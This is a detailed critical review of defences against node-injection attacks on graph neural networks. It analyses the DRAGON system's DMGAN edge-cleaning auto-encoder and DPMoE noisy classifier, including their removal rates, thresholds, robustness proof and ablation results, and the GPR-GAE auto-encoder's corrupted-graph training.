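How well a node's degree helps to identify it as fake depends on the network. A fake node on grb-cora may have 20 edges, while the average real node has about 3.8. On grb-flickr the figures are 100 and 10, but on grb-reddit they are 200 and 100, so a fake node there would stand out no more than a moderately active real one. Yuan and colleagues repeat the benchmark's argument that a defender who notices a change in the degree distribution still cannot tell which nodes caused it. DMGAN makes little direct use of degree. Its edge decoder receives only the product of two representations, which degree affects through the GCN's weighting of neighbours.

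### The encoder averages before the decoder compares

All of these signals must pass through the encoder while the malicious edges are still in the graph, so those edges influence the evidence used to identify them.

In the earlier example, a target with the feature 0.4 has three real neighbours, and the average over all four nodes is 0.45. An attacker now links the target to one fake node with the feature −0.94. A decoder that multiplied the raw features would get −0.38 and reject the edge. But suppose the fake node has twenty targets whose features average 0.45, and the encoder takes a plain average over each node and its neighbours. The fake node's representation is then

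$$\frac{-0.94 + 20 \times 0.45}{21} \approx 0.38$$

and the target's is 0.17. Their product is 0.07, so the two nodes now appear to be mildly similar. The fake node's own feature makes up less than 5% of its representation, and the rest comes from its targets. In a real GCN, its share is smaller still if the targets have fewer edges than the fake node does.

A fake node is best disguised when its targets resemble each other. If it were linked to papers on seven topics, its representation would blend all seven and might not match any one target well.

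Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, call this problem adversarial smoothing and add that decoders based on products of representations make it worse because they favour similar nodes. DMGAN's decoder could in principle learn a different rule, but it learns from a clean graph, where similarity is usually a sign of a genuine edge, and nothing in its training would teach it that an attacker may have caused the similarity.

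Lee and Park also replaced the encoder of their own cleaner, GPR-GAE, with an ordinary two-layer GCN and measured classification accuracy on CiteSeer. The altered cleaner did poorly, particularly under attack. This supports the general argument but does not measure how much this weakness affects DMGAN, because their attack changed edges between existing nodes and DMGAN has only one GCN layer, which mixes less information than two. *SPMGAE*, a masked auto-encoder from 2025, is based on a similar criticism of its predecessors, most of which assume unattacked data. It adds a module that prunes the raw graph before the auto-encoder processes it.

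DMGAN learns from hidden edges, but it is unclear whether DRAGON also hides each edge while scoring it. Yuan and colleagues list masking the attacked graph as a step in DMGAN's pipeline but do not mention it when describing the attack stage. Hiding the malicious edge would not help in the example. The target's representation would return to 0.45, but the fake node would stay at 0.38 because it still has nineteen other targets. The product of the two values would rise to 0.17, making the edge seem more plausible than before. Hiding all of a node's edges would remove the contamination but leave only raw features to compare, as in the old similarity rules. GPR-GAE instead keeps each node's own features separate from the averages over its neighbours.

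### Removal rates on Cora

Yuan and colleagues measured how many edges DMGAN deletes from grb-cora under FGSM at each attack intensity. They borrow the term "false negative" from edge prediction for an edge that is in the graph but that the decoder rejects. The defender wants this outcome for malicious edges. The table gives these figures as the malicious removal rate, the share of malicious edges that DMGAN deletes, and the normal-edge loss, the share of genuine edges that it deletes by mistake.

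| Intensity | Injected nodes | Malicious edges, at most | Malicious removal rate | Normal-edge loss | Malicious share before cleaning | Malicious share after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | – | 4.6% | 0% | 0% |
| I | 135 | 2,700 | 36.2% | 5.9% | 34% | 26% |
| II | 270 | 5,400 | 32.6% | 6.5% | 51% | 43% |
| III | 405 | 8,100 | 30.9% | 6.9% | 61% | 54% |
| IV | 540 | 10,800 | 27.6% | 7.1% | 68% | 62% |
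| V | 675 | 13,500 | 25.1% | 7.4% | 72% | 68% |

The last two columns are calculations, not measurements. They assume that every injected node uses its maximum of 20 edges and that the rates apply to all 5,148 genuine edges. If $M$ and $G$ are the numbers of malicious and genuine edges, $r$ is the removal rate and $\ell$ is the normal-edge loss, the malicious share after cleaning is

$$\frac{M(1-r)}{M(1-r) + G(1-\ell)}$$

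At intensity I, pruning leaves about 1,723 of the 2,700 malicious edges and 4,844 of the 5,148 genuine ones, which lowers the malicious share of edges from 34% to 26%. At intensity V, it leaves about 10,112 malicious edges and 4,767 genuine ones, and the malicious share falls only from 72% to 68%.

At intensity I, DMGAN is about six times as likely to delete a malicious edge as a genuine one, and roughly three quarters of the edges it deletes are malicious. The number of malicious edges it removes rises from about 980 at intensity I to about 3,390 at intensity V. Yuan and colleagues are therefore right that it continues to remove many malicious edges as the attack grows, but the number the attacker adds rises much faster.

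The introduction to the DMGAN paper describes the cleaner's output as a "(nearly) clean graph with very few injected nodes connected to clean nodes", but the paper's reported removal rates contradict this. If every fake node has twenty edges, the share of fake nodes that lose all their edges cannot exceed the removal rate. The two would be equal only if the cleaner deleted every edge of some fake nodes and none of the others'. At least 86 of the 135 fake nodes must therefore remain connected at intensity I, and at least 505 of 675 at intensity V. If the cleaner deleted each malicious edge independently, nearly all the fake nodes would remain connected. To reduce malicious edges to 5% of the remaining edges without losing more genuine ones, DMGAN would need a removal rate of about 91% at intensity I and 98% at intensity V.

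These attacks are heavy, as even intensity I has more than twice the benchmark's limit of 60 fake nodes for this dataset. At that limit, 19% of the edges would be malicious before cleaning, and 14% would be malicious afterwards if the rates for intensity I still applied. DMGAN might do a little better, since its removal rate is higher when there are fewer fake nodes, but Yuan and colleagues did not measure it there.

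The proportions are worse for the attacked nodes than for the graph as a whole. If the attacker spreads the edges evenly over the 804 test nodes, each test node has on average 3.4 fake neighbours at intensity I, and cleaning reduces this to 2.1. Each also has about 3.2 genuine neighbours, of which cleaning keeps 3.0. At intensity V, cleaning reduces the number of fake neighbours from 16.8 to 12.6, which is about four times the number of genuine neighbours that remain.

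The normal-edge loss is also evidence of contamination. It rises with each increase in attack intensity, from 4.6% to 7.4%, or from about 237 edges to 381, even though the genuine edges, the features of the nodes they join and the cleaner's parameters stay the same. Yuan and colleagues give no margin of error for these rates, but such a steady rise is unlikely to be chance. The fake nodes must be changing the scores of genuine edges by altering the representations of the nodes at their ends. In the numerical example, a target with seventeen fake neighbours would have a representation of −0.68, so it would no longer resemble an unattacked paper that it really cites.

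DMGAN's removal rate falls under a heavy attack, which is harder to explain. By the same arithmetic, the target at −0.68 would differ sharply from the fake nodes at 0.38, which should make malicious edges easier to detect. The example is too simple to explain the fall because it uses one number per node, while DMGAN uses 128. In a real attack, the fake nodes also differ from one another, and the attacker computes new features for them at each intensity.

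### Where to set the cut-off

Yuan and colleagues write that "a reconstruction rate of 0.3" gives a good balance between removing malicious edges and keeping genuine ones. They don't define "reconstruction rate" in the paper or in their slides.

The most natural reading is that 0.3 is the cut-off $\tau$, because the share of deleted edges would then vary from graph to graph, as it does in the reported results, but this is a guess. It might instead be the part of the graph left visible by the mask rate of 0.7. If the results come from the same setting, 0.3 cannot be the share of edges that DMGAN keeps, which is 95.4% without an attack. It also cannot be the share that DMGAN deletes, which is 4.6% without an attack and, by the same calculation as in the table, about 16% at intensity I and 20% at intensity V.

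If the cut-off of 0.3 is correct, it is lenient, because DMGAN would delete only edges that score 0.3 or lower. For an ideally trained model, node pairs with a score of 0.3 are 2.3 times as common among random non-edges as among real edges.

A higher cut-off would delete more malicious edges but also more genuine ones, and the measured rates allow a rough estimate of this trade-off. The estimate assumes that, on some suitable scale, the scores of genuine and malicious edges form two bell curves of equal width. At intensity I, the centres of the curves would then be 1.2 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off that removed 80% of malicious edges would also remove 36% of genuine ones. At intensity V, the centres would be less than 0.8 standard deviations apart, and removing 80% of malicious edges would also remove 53% of genuine ones. More than half of the remaining edges would still be malicious.

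The same assumption gives an AUC of about 80% at intensity I and 71% at intensity V. MaskGAE scored about 96% on Cora against random pairs. The datasets and models differ somewhat, but the gap is consistent with the earlier concern about training without malicious edges.

The best cut-off also depends on the strength of the attack, which the defender does not know in advance. Without an attack, every deletion is a mistake. If an edge's score is equally common among genuine and malicious edges, the edge has a 34% chance of being malicious at intensity I, and it may be worth keeping. At intensity V, the chance is 72%, and deleting it makes more sense. No fixed cut-off can be right in all three situations. Fan and colleagues make the same objection to the older cleaners, arguing that a preset threshold or deletion ratio can remove too many or too few edges because nobody knows how many should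 be removed. They propose working out the stopping point from the attacked graph itself.

A defender can estimate the normal-edge loss in advance by running the cleaner on clean data. On grb-cora, the estimate would have been 4.6%, well below the 7.4% that DMGAN loses under the heaviest attack. Measuring the removal rate requires simulating an attack, and the result applies only to attacks of that kind. Yuan and colleagues seem to have chosen their value from tests on Cora under FGSM, so the Cora results under that attack may slightly overstate performance.

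They consider the loss of genuine edges minor and cite earlier research to claim that noise at this level lowers accuracy by less than 3%. The cited paper is about generating molecules, so the reference is probably a mistake. If each genuine edge had the same chance of deletion, a node with three neighbours would have a 13% chance of losing at least one of them when there is no attack and a 21% chance at intensity V. But the loss is not evenly spread, and the risk is probably higher for nodes with unusual but genuine connections, since DMGAN deletes whatever looks unlikely.

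A hard cut-off of 0.3 treats edges with scores of 0.29 and 0.31 differently, keeping one and deleting the other. Lee and Park compared their usual method, which adjusts edge weights gradually over several steps, with a version that deletes edges in a single step using a cut-off of 0.1. On CiteSeer, the single-step version was more accurate on the clean graph but lost more accuracy under attack. The two versions differ in both the number of steps and the use of a cut-off, so the experiment does not show which caused the difference.

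### Time and memory

DMGAN scores only the edges present in the attacked graph. On grb-reddit at intensity V, the attacker can add up to 3 million edges to the 11.6 million genuine ones, so DMGAN computes at most 14.6 million scores to clean the graph.

Scoring an edge takes little computation. Multiplying the two representations takes 128 multiplications, and a decoder that reduces the result to 64 numbers and then to one needs about 8,300 more. For 14.6 million edges, this comes to roughly 120 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in well under a second. Storing all the products at once would take about 7.5 GB, but the defender can use far less memory by scoring the edges in batches.

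Yuan and colleagues give the running time of DMGAN as

$$O\big(l_1 d^2 N' + l_2 d^2 (N' + 2dE')\big)$$

where $N'$ and $E'$ are the numbers of nodes and edges after masking, $d$ is the length of a representation, and $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the numbers of layers in the encoder and decoder. The factor of 2 presumably reflects training, in which each hidden edge comes with a non-edge. The formula looks slightly wrong, since it gives each edge a cost of $d^3$ when one layer of the decoder needs only about $d^2$ operations. It also leaves out the cost of passing messages along the edges. Neither point changes the conclusion that, for a fixed network size, time grows linearly with the numbers of nodes and edges. Memory does too:

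$$O\big(l_1 d (N' + d) + l_2 d (N' + 2E' + 2d)\big)$$

DRAGON took 23 seconds to train on grb-cora, a graph small enough for even GNNGuard and the low-rank defence to handle. An undefended graph attention network took 4 seconds, GNNGuard took 63 seconds, and the low-rank defence took nearly five and a half minutes.

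## How much accuracy edge removal adds

On grb-cora, DMGAN failed to remove nearly two thirds of the malicious edges under the lightest attack and three quarters under the heaviest. Yet the full DRAGON system classified 83.3% of the test nodes correctly under the heaviest attack, compared with 84.1% without an attack. Much of this resilience comes from DPMoE, the classifier that runs after DMGAN, so the two parts must be tested separately to show how much edge removal adds.

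### A classifier with built-in noise

DPMoE is a graph attention network (GAT) whose layers add random noise to every node's representation. For a representation $h$, a layer first computes

$$M(h) = h + \mu\,\mathcal{N}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\mu$ scales the noise up or down. The layer then multiplies the result by a learned matrix and combines each node with its neighbours as usual.

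Yuan and colleagues found that no single value of $\mu$ worked well in all conditions. On Cora, models with more noise lost less accuracy as the attack grew, but were less accurate without an attack. They therefore split each layer into several sub-networks, called experts, with different amounts of noise, and added a gate that chooses among them for each node:

$$\text{DPMoE}(h) = \sum_{i \in T} p_i(h)\, W_i\,(h + \mu_i\,\mathcal{N})$$

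Here $W_i$ is the matrix of expert $i$, $p_i(h)$ is the weight the gate gives that expert, and $T$ contains the few experts with the highest weights. On Cora, the gate picks two of ten experts, whose noise scales rise in equal steps from 0.3 to 3.0. On the other datasets it picks one of four.

Yuan and colleagues write in their slides that they aim to match the amount of noise to the intensity of the attack. But the gate receives only the node's current representation, so it has to estimate from that how badly the node is affected. DRAGON's standard version is trained without attacks, so training favors experts with little noise and gives the gate no examples of nodes that need more.

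Yuan and colleagues write that the gate switches to noisier experts as the attack grows. They support this with accuracy curves rather than counts of the experts it chose. Another test shows only that the gate can avoid excessive noise. Under the lightest attack on Cora, accuracy was 82.5% with three experts, 84.2% with ten and 83.9% with 150. If the noise scale kept rising in steps of 0.3, the noisiest of the 150 experts had a scale of 45. That much noise would drown out any real feature, so the gate must have mostly ignored such experts.

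It is also unclear why noise should help. In the earlier example, an attacker lowered the target's average from 0.45 to −0.01 by adding two fake nodes. If the classifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each node, the noise averages out to zero, so it does not move the target's average back towards 0.45. The classifier would be wrong about half the time instead of always. With a single fake node, the average is still 0.17 and the undefended classifier is right, but the noisy one would be wrong about 22% of the time.

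The benefit probably comes from training. A model that has to classify nodes correctly despite the noise cannot rely on small differences between features. It also learns smaller weights, so extreme values in a fake node's features affect its predictions less.

### What the robustness proposition covers

DPMoE takes its noise formula from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing whether any one person's record is in the data. A random procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs $D$ and $D'$ and any set of outputs $O$,

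$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, two similar inputs produce nearly the same distribution of outputs. For a classifier, the two inputs are a node's representation with and without the attacker's influence. Gaussian noise ensures this if its standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\epsilon$ and the two inputs are at most 1 apart.

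The proposition assumes that the classifier's output satisfies this definition. Let $\mathbb{E}f_k(h)$ be the probability the classifier gives to the correct class $k$, averaged over the noise. If

$$\mathbb{E}f_k(h) > e^{2\epsilon} \max_{i \neq k} \mathbb{E}f_i(h) + (1 + e^{\epsilon})\,\delta$$

then class $k$ keeps the highest average probability for every altered representation $h'$ within that distance. The proof applies the privacy inequality twice. The correct class can fall no lower than $(\mathbb{E}f_k(h) - \delta)/e^{\epsilon}$, and no rival can rise above $e^{\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}f_i(h) + \delta$. The condition keeps the first number above the second.

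For example, let $\epsilon$ be 0.5 and $\delta$ be 0.01, and suppose the classifier gives the correct class 0.70 and its closest rival 0.20. The condition holds because 0.70 is above the threshold of 0.57. After the attack, the correct class has at least 0.42 and the rival at most 0.34. But this requires noise with a standard deviation of 6.2, while the features of grb-cora only range from −0.94 to 0.94.

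DRAGON's noise can be much weaker in practice than in the proof, where Yuan and colleagues set every $\mu$ to 1. Their experiments use scales starting at 0.3 or 0.1. Multiplying the noise by 0.3 is equivalent to dividing $\epsilon$ by 0.3, which raises it from 0.5 to about 1.7. With two classes, the correct one would then need an average probability of about 97%, up from 74%, for the proposition to protect a node. The usual proof of the noise formula also doesn't cover this case, because it requires $\epsilon$ to be below 1. The settings they list for DPMoE include $\mu$ but not $\epsilon$ or $\delta$, so they aren't enough to calculate which nodes the proposition protects.

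The assumption of differential privacy is not well supported either. Yuan and colleagues justify it by a standard result that any calculation on a private output remains private. However, the gate uses the representation before the experts add their noise. The gate has some random noise of its own, but Yuan and colleagues do not analyse in their proof how much protection that gives.

The distance limit is also strict compared with a real attack. On grb-cora, where each node has 302 features, if a node and its three real neighbours have features near zero, adding two fake neighbours with every feature at its maximum allowed value moves the average by about 5.4. This does not measure how far an attack moves the representations in later layers, which work on a different scale, but nothing keeps that change below 1. Yuan and colleagues note that one could in principle solve for the largest number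 of fake nodes the classifier can withstand, but they do not do so.

None of this guarantees anything about DMGAN, because the proposition concerns changes in the representation that reaches the noisy layers and sets no minimum for how many malicious edges the cleaner removes. If the cleaner misses too many, the change may be too large for the proposition to apply.

### Results on five graphs

For their main experiment, Yuan and colleagues attacked the five benchmark graphs with FGSM at five intensities and ran each test five times. Intensity I uses 1,000 fake nodes on Flickr, 3,000 on Reddit and 4,000 on AMiner, and intensity V uses five times as many. The settings for CiteSeer list 160 fake nodes at every intensity. This is probably a copying error, because one competing model's accuracy on CiteSeer falls steadily from 57.3% to 24.0% over the five levels, and the CiteSeer plots extend to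 800 fake nodes, five times 160.

They also tested adversarial training, in which the defender adds simulated fake nodes to the training graph so that the model learns to classify correctly despite them. The next table gives accuracy in percent at attack intensity V, except in the two columns marked "clean", which give accuracy with no attack.

| Dataset | GAT, clean | GAT | GAT with GNNGuard | GAT, adversarially trained | DRAGON, clean | DRAGON | DRAGON, adversarially trained |
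|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.6 | 14.3 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 80.4 |
| CiteSeer | 72.0 | 13.5 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 70.6 |
| Flickr | 50.0 | 24.9 | out of memory | 42.4 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 47.5 |
| Reddit | 95.8 | 93.1 | out of memory | 95.2 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| AMiner | 66.8 | 23.8 | out of memory | 61.1 | 64.3 | 49.7 | 62.0 |

On the first four graphs, DRAGON without adversarial training has the highest accuracy under attack. Reddit provides little evidence for this, because the attack lowers even the undefended GAT's accuracy by less than three points. Some of DRAGON's leads are smaller than Yuan and colleagues suggest. On CiteSeer at intensity V, they report a lead of 12.5 points over GAME, an adversarially trained model that they call the most competitive alternative, but the best alternative there, GAT with GNNGuard, is only 2.8 points behind. On Flickr,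 they report a lead of 10.4 points over GAME, but another adversarially trained model is 5.0 points behind.

The results on AMiner contradict Yuan and colleagues' claim of "comprehensive superiority over other baselines". The adversarially trained GAT is more accurate than standard DRAGON at every attack intensity, by 2.1 points at the lightest and 19.6 at intensity IV. The table gives a gap of 11.4 points at intensity V, but the DRAGON figure is doubtful because it implies that accuracy rose from 42.5% to 49.7% as the attack grew stronger. A separate table reports 39.7% for the same test, and only this lower figure fits the 15.9-point difference from the base model given in the text. The true gap is therefore probably 21.4 points.

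Yuan and colleagues attribute the weakness on AMiner to its having only 100 features per node, because they believe noise works better with more features. This fits CiteSeer and Reddit, which have 768 and 602 features and lose little accuracy. But Flickr, with 500 features, loses 3.9 points at intensity V, while Cora, with 302, loses 0.8. Other differences could explain the AMiner result equally well. DPMoE's noise starts at a scale of 0.1 on AMiner, compared with 0.3 on Cora, CiteSeer and Flickr, and DRAGON also uses GNNGuard on the two smallest graphs.

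Adversarial training has an advantage in this comparison because it simulates FGSM, the attack used in the test. Still, the simulated attack on AMiner has only 500 fake nodes and ten gradient steps, while the test attack at intensity V has 20,000 nodes and a thousand steps. Zheng and colleagues had already found that adversarial training and layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network on a stable scale, can make ordinary models much more robust. A defender should therefore try these simpler measures before adding a cleaner.

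The closest comparison between DRAGON and an ordinary classifier is between their adversarially trained versions, since both use plain GAT layers on every dataset. At intensity V, DRAGON's cleaner and noise together add 0.3 points of accuracy on Reddit, 0.9 on AMiner, 1.1 on Cora, 1.8 on CiteSeer and 5.1 on Flickr.

DRAGON is also resilient to attacks other than FGSM. In a test at intensity V, apparently on Flickr, its accuracy was 51.2% under SPEIT (the winning attack of the 2020 KDD Cup), 51.3% under PGD (a gradient attack, like FGSM) and 48.7% under TDGIA. Yuan and colleagues also tested DRAGON against two edge modification attacks on Cora, where it scored 78.8% and 78.4%, compared with 62.2% and 64.5% for a GCN. The best alternative scored 78.0% and 77.2%, within about one or two standard errors of DRAGON, so DRAGON's lead over it is uncertain.

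### The cleaner and the noise, one at a time

Yuan and colleagues also removed the cleaner, the noisy classifier or both. The table gives the resulting accuracy at intensity V.

| Dataset | Neither | Cleaner only | DPMoE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 75.2 | 76.1 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| CiteSeer | 69.6 | 71.1 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| Flickr | 24.9 | 33.7 | 47.7 | 48.8 |
| AMiner | 23.8 | 28.1 | 26.5 | 39.7 |

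On Cora, CiteSeer and Flickr, almost all of the improvement comes from DPMoE. Adding the cleaner to it raises accuracy by 0.3, 0.3 and 1.1 points.

The small gains on Cora and CiteSeer are hard to interpret because the model with neither part already had a defence. Yuan and colleagues call it a "vanilla GAT", but their settings specify GAT with GNNGuard as the base for these two graphs. The results match the settings, since the base scores 75.2% on Cora and an undefended GAT scores 14.3%. The cleaner could only help with the malicious edges that GNNGuard missed, so these figures are weak evidence of how much it would help an undefended classifier.

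The differences are also too small to be reliable. In the ablation, DRAGON's 83.3% on Cora has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and the result for DPMoE without the cleaner has a standard deviation of 2.1, so a difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance. In the main table, the same 83.3% has a standard deviation of only 0.3. GAT with GNNGuard scores 79.4% in the main table, higher than the ablation's base with or without the cleaner, so whatever caused that discrepancy has a larger effect than the cleaner does.

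Flickr is a better test because its base model is an undefended GAT. The attack at intensity V lowers that model's accuracy by 25.1 points, and the cleaner recovers 8.8 of them, or about a third. This figure is imprecise because the undefended GAT's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, which gives its five-run average a standard error of 4.4. The gain is more convincing because it appears at every attack intensity. The next table shows how many points DMGAN adds to each classifier on Flickr.

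| Classifier | No attack | I | II | III | IV | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GAT | +0.2 | +0.8 | +2.9 | +7.0 | +8.8 | +8.8 |
| DPMoE | −0.2 | +0.4 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +1.8 | +1.1 |

Edge removal adds more accuracy to the undefended GAT when the attack does more damage. With DPMoE, less damage remains to repair, and edge removal adds the most accuracy at intensity II.

The degree loss made little difference under light attacks, but it matters at intensity V. There, an otherwise undefended GAT scores 30.3% with a cleaner trained only to predict edges and 33.7% with one also trained to predict degrees. Adding the edge-only cleaner to DPMoE barely changes accuracy (47.6%, compared with 47.7% for DPMoE alone). Predicting degrees during training evidently improves the encoder's representations.

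On AMiner, the cleaner and DPMoE reinforce each other mainly under heavy attacks. At intensity V, the cleaner alone adds 4.3 points and DPMoE alone adds 2.7, but together they add 15.9. At intensity II, they add 5.0 and 5.5 points separately and 9.2 together, which is slightly less than the sum of the separate gains.

One possible explanation is that DPMoE can tolerate a limited number of fake neighbours and fails when there are more. If the cleaner brings many nodes back below that limit, it can raise accuracy a lot without removing most of the malicious edges. On Flickr, DPMoE withstands even intensity V without the cleaner, so the cleaner rarely has this effect. Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could by recording how many fake neighbours each correctly classified node has before and after cleaning.

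When nobody attacks, the cleaner lowers accuracy on AMiner from 66.8% to 64.8% with an undefended GAT and from 66.3% to 64.3% with DPMoE. On the other three graphs in the ablation, it lowers DPMoE's accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. A loss of two points may be acceptable for a system that expects constant attacks, but it is hard to justify if attacks are rare.

### Comparison with other structural defences

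Most of the older structural defences also work without simulated attacks, so they are natural baselines for a cleaner. On Flickr, Yuan and colleagues tested the Jaccard pruning rule (GCN-Jaccard) and the anomaly detector CoLA. They also tested GARNET, which learns a low-rank version of the graph, and SoftMedian, which replaces the average over neighbours with a weighted mean that gives little weight to outliers.

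| Defence | No attack | I | II | III | IV | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GAT) | 50.0 | 47.8 | 44.1 | 34.2 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| DMGAN with GAT | 50.2 | 48.6 | 47.0 | 41.2 | 33.3 | 33.7 |
| GARNET | 51.8 | 49.9 | 42.1 | 35.6 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| SoftMedian | 51.0 | 48.3 | 46.2 | 39.8 | 27.2 | 28.7 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 47.3 | 41.2 | 33.6 | 18.3 | 14.8 | 15.4 |
| CoLA | 38.2 | 25.7 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
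| Adversarial training (GAT) | 44.2 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 42.4 |

From intensity II onwards, DMGAN is the best of the structural defences. Its lead over SoftMedian is about a point at intensities II and III, but grows to five or six points under heavier attacks. GARNET is slightly better than DMGAN under the lightest attack and with no attack.

DMGAN's final score is eighteen points higher than GCN-Jaccard's, but most of that gap seems to come from the networks they defend. At intensity V, an undefended GCN scores only 9.1%, far below the undefended GAT. If GCN-Jaccard used the same GCN, its simple similarity rule added 6.3 points, while DMGAN added 8.8 to a GAT. At intensity III, the gains are 4.8 and 7.0 points. Learning from the clean graph therefore seems to add two or three points more than a fixed rule does.

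Adversarial training keeps the GAT's accuracy nearly constant across attack intensities, but lowers it by almost six points when there is no attack. The cleaner is more accurate up to intensity II. The adversarially trained model then leads by 1.9 points at intensity III and 8.7 at intensity V. Even intensity I exceeds the benchmark's limit of 600 fake nodes for this graph, so the cleaner would be the better choice within the benchmark's rules. But an undefended GAT loses only 2.2 points at intensity I, and the cleaner recovers just 0.8 of them.

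### Tests by other researchers

Independent evidence on DRAGON is scarce. In *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, Feng, Ma and Dai (2025) compared its classifier with their own mixture-of-experts defence, RGMoE, but did not mention the cleaner. Their attacks also corrupt the training graph, whereas DMGAN needs a clean graph to learn from.

They injected fake nodes with TDGIA into three graphs and averaged the accuracy over three runs:

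| Dataset | Fake nodes × edges per node | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | DRAGON's classifier | GNNGuard | RGMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 40 × 3 | 85.3 | 69.8 | 78.8 | 80.5 | 80.6 |
| Flickr | 5,000 × 10 | 44.2 | 43.2 | 42.7 | 44.9 | 49.6 |
| OGB-Arxiv | 1,000 × 50 | 62.3 | 58.8 | 61.8 | 57.1 | 63.3 |

DRAGON's classifier recovers nine of the 15.6 accuracy points lost on Cora and three of the 3.5 lost on OGB-Arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers. On Flickr it scores half a point below the undefended GCN, whereas Yuan and colleagues measured a gain of nearly 23 points at intensity V. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the attack by Feng and colleagues lowered the GCN's accuracy by only one point, leaving almost nothing to recover.

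The noisy classifier handled edge modification less well. When the attacker could change 10% of the edges in Cora, it scored 56.6%, compared with 56.0% for a plain GCN and 66.1% for GNNGuard. On Flickr, under the same limit, it scored 5.2 points higher than the GCN. Feng and colleagues also tested backdoors, which are patterns planted in the training graph that later let the attacker trigger a chosen prediction. One backdoor attack, UGBA, succeeded against DRAGON's classifier 84% to 99% of the time across the four graphs they tried.

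These tests support the claim that noise can help against injected nodes, but the benefit varies greatly between graphs and attacks. No comparable outside tests of the edge-removing auto-encoder seem to exist, so the evidence for how much it contributes still comes from the experiments by Yuan and colleagues.

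## Training the auto-encoder on deliberately corrupted graphs

DMGAN trains on a clean graph with edges missing, so its encoder never passes messages along false edges until it has to clean an attacked graph. GPR-GAE, the Generalized PageRank graph auto-encoder that Lee and Park presented in 2025, removes this mismatch by training on a graph with many false edges added and learning to restore the original.

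Lee and Park arrive at this design through a criticism of adversarial training. They split the loss of an adversarially trained classifier into two parts:

$$L = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unaffected}}\big[\ell(G)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\max_{G'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{affected}}\big[\ell(G')\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of nodes with no altered edge within the network's reach, and $\ell$ is the error on one node, in either the clean graph $G$ or the attacked graph $G'$. The split only groups the terms of an average, so it doesn't prove that the two parts conflict. They may conflict because a heavy attack can change a node's neighbourhood so much that the node's label can no longer be inferred from it, and the classifier then learns nothing useful from the example. Adversarial training therefore tends to use light attacks. A cleaner doesn't predict labels, so it can train on much more heavily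 damaged graphs.

### Insert, mask, reweight

At each training step, Lee and Park's procedure makes a new corrupted copy of the clean graph. It picks unlinked pairs of nodes uniformly at random and links them, until there are 1.5 times as many false edges as genuine ones. It then hides 20% of the genuine edges and 20% of the false ones. Finally, it gives each remaining edge a random weight, with the largest possible weight three times the smallest.

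In a graph the size of Cora, with 2,708 nodes and 5,278 edges, this adds 7,917 false edges. The average node then has 3.9 genuine edges and 5.8 false ones. By this count, the damage lies between intensities I and II in DRAGON's tests on grb-cora, where each test node had an average of 3.4 and 6.7 fake neighbours respectively. Masking then leaves 4,222 genuine edges and 6,334 false ones, so 60% of the edges the encoder uses are false.

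The inserted edges are random pairs, like the non-edges in DMGAN's loss. If GPR-GAE uses an ordinary cross-entropy loss, its ideal score therefore has the same meaning as DMGAN's. But GPR-GAE's inserted edges also carry messages, whereas DMGAN's non-edges appear only in the loss. GPR-GAE's encoder has to learn representations that remain informative even when more than half the neighbours come from inserted edges.

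Lee and Park still trained the cleaner on random damage rather than attacks, so that it would learn a general direction back to the clean graph from many kinds of corruption. There is some reason to expect this training to help against attacks, because random edges in a citation network mostly join papers on different topics, and so do the edges of many damaging attacks. But examples resembling a malicious edge between two similar papers are as rare in this training as they were in DMGAN's.

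The masking step keeps a smaller version of DMGAN's task because the loss also covers the hidden edges. Reweighting prepares the network for repeated cleaning, in which every pass after the first receives edges with unequal weights. Lee and Park tested simpler versions on CiteSeer, using a transfer attack. Removing the reweighting and lowering the insertion ratio from 1.5 to 0.5 each gave worse overall results than the full method.

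### The restoration loss and a probable misprint

Let $E$ be the genuine edges, $E_{\text{inj}}$ the inserted ones and $\hat{A}_{ij}$ the score for the pair $i,j$. Lee and Park print the restoration loss as

$$L_{\text{restore}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E} \log\big(1-\hat{A}_{ij}\big) + \frac{1}{|E_{\text{inj}}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E_{\text{inj}}} \log \hat{A}_{ij}$$

Minimising this pushes scores in the right direction, towards 1 for genuine edges and 0 for inserted ones. But it is not the ordinary cross-entropy, which would use $-\log \hat{A}_{ij}$ for genuine edges and $-\log(1-\hat{A}_{ij})$ for inserted ones. The difference is easiest to see for a single genuine edge:

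| Score of a genuine edge | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.303 | 0.693 | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| Loss as printed | −0.105 | −0.693 | −2.303 | −4.605 |

Cross-entropy can't fall below zero, and it rewards correcting mistakes more than becoming surer of correct predictions. Raising a score from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers cross-entropy by 1.61, while raising a score from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers it by less than 0.1. The printed loss does the reverse, falling by 0.59 in the first case and 2.3 in the second. It also has no lower limit, so a network could keep reducing it by becoming more certain about one edge while getting many others wrong.

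The printed loss formula is probably a mistake. For a type of node pair that occurs among both genuine and inserted edges, the loss is lowest at a score of exactly 0 or 1, which makes little sense because the method depends on intermediate scores. Lee and Park say they use binary cross-entropy in a separate link prediction experiment. Their released code would show which loss they used for the cleaner.

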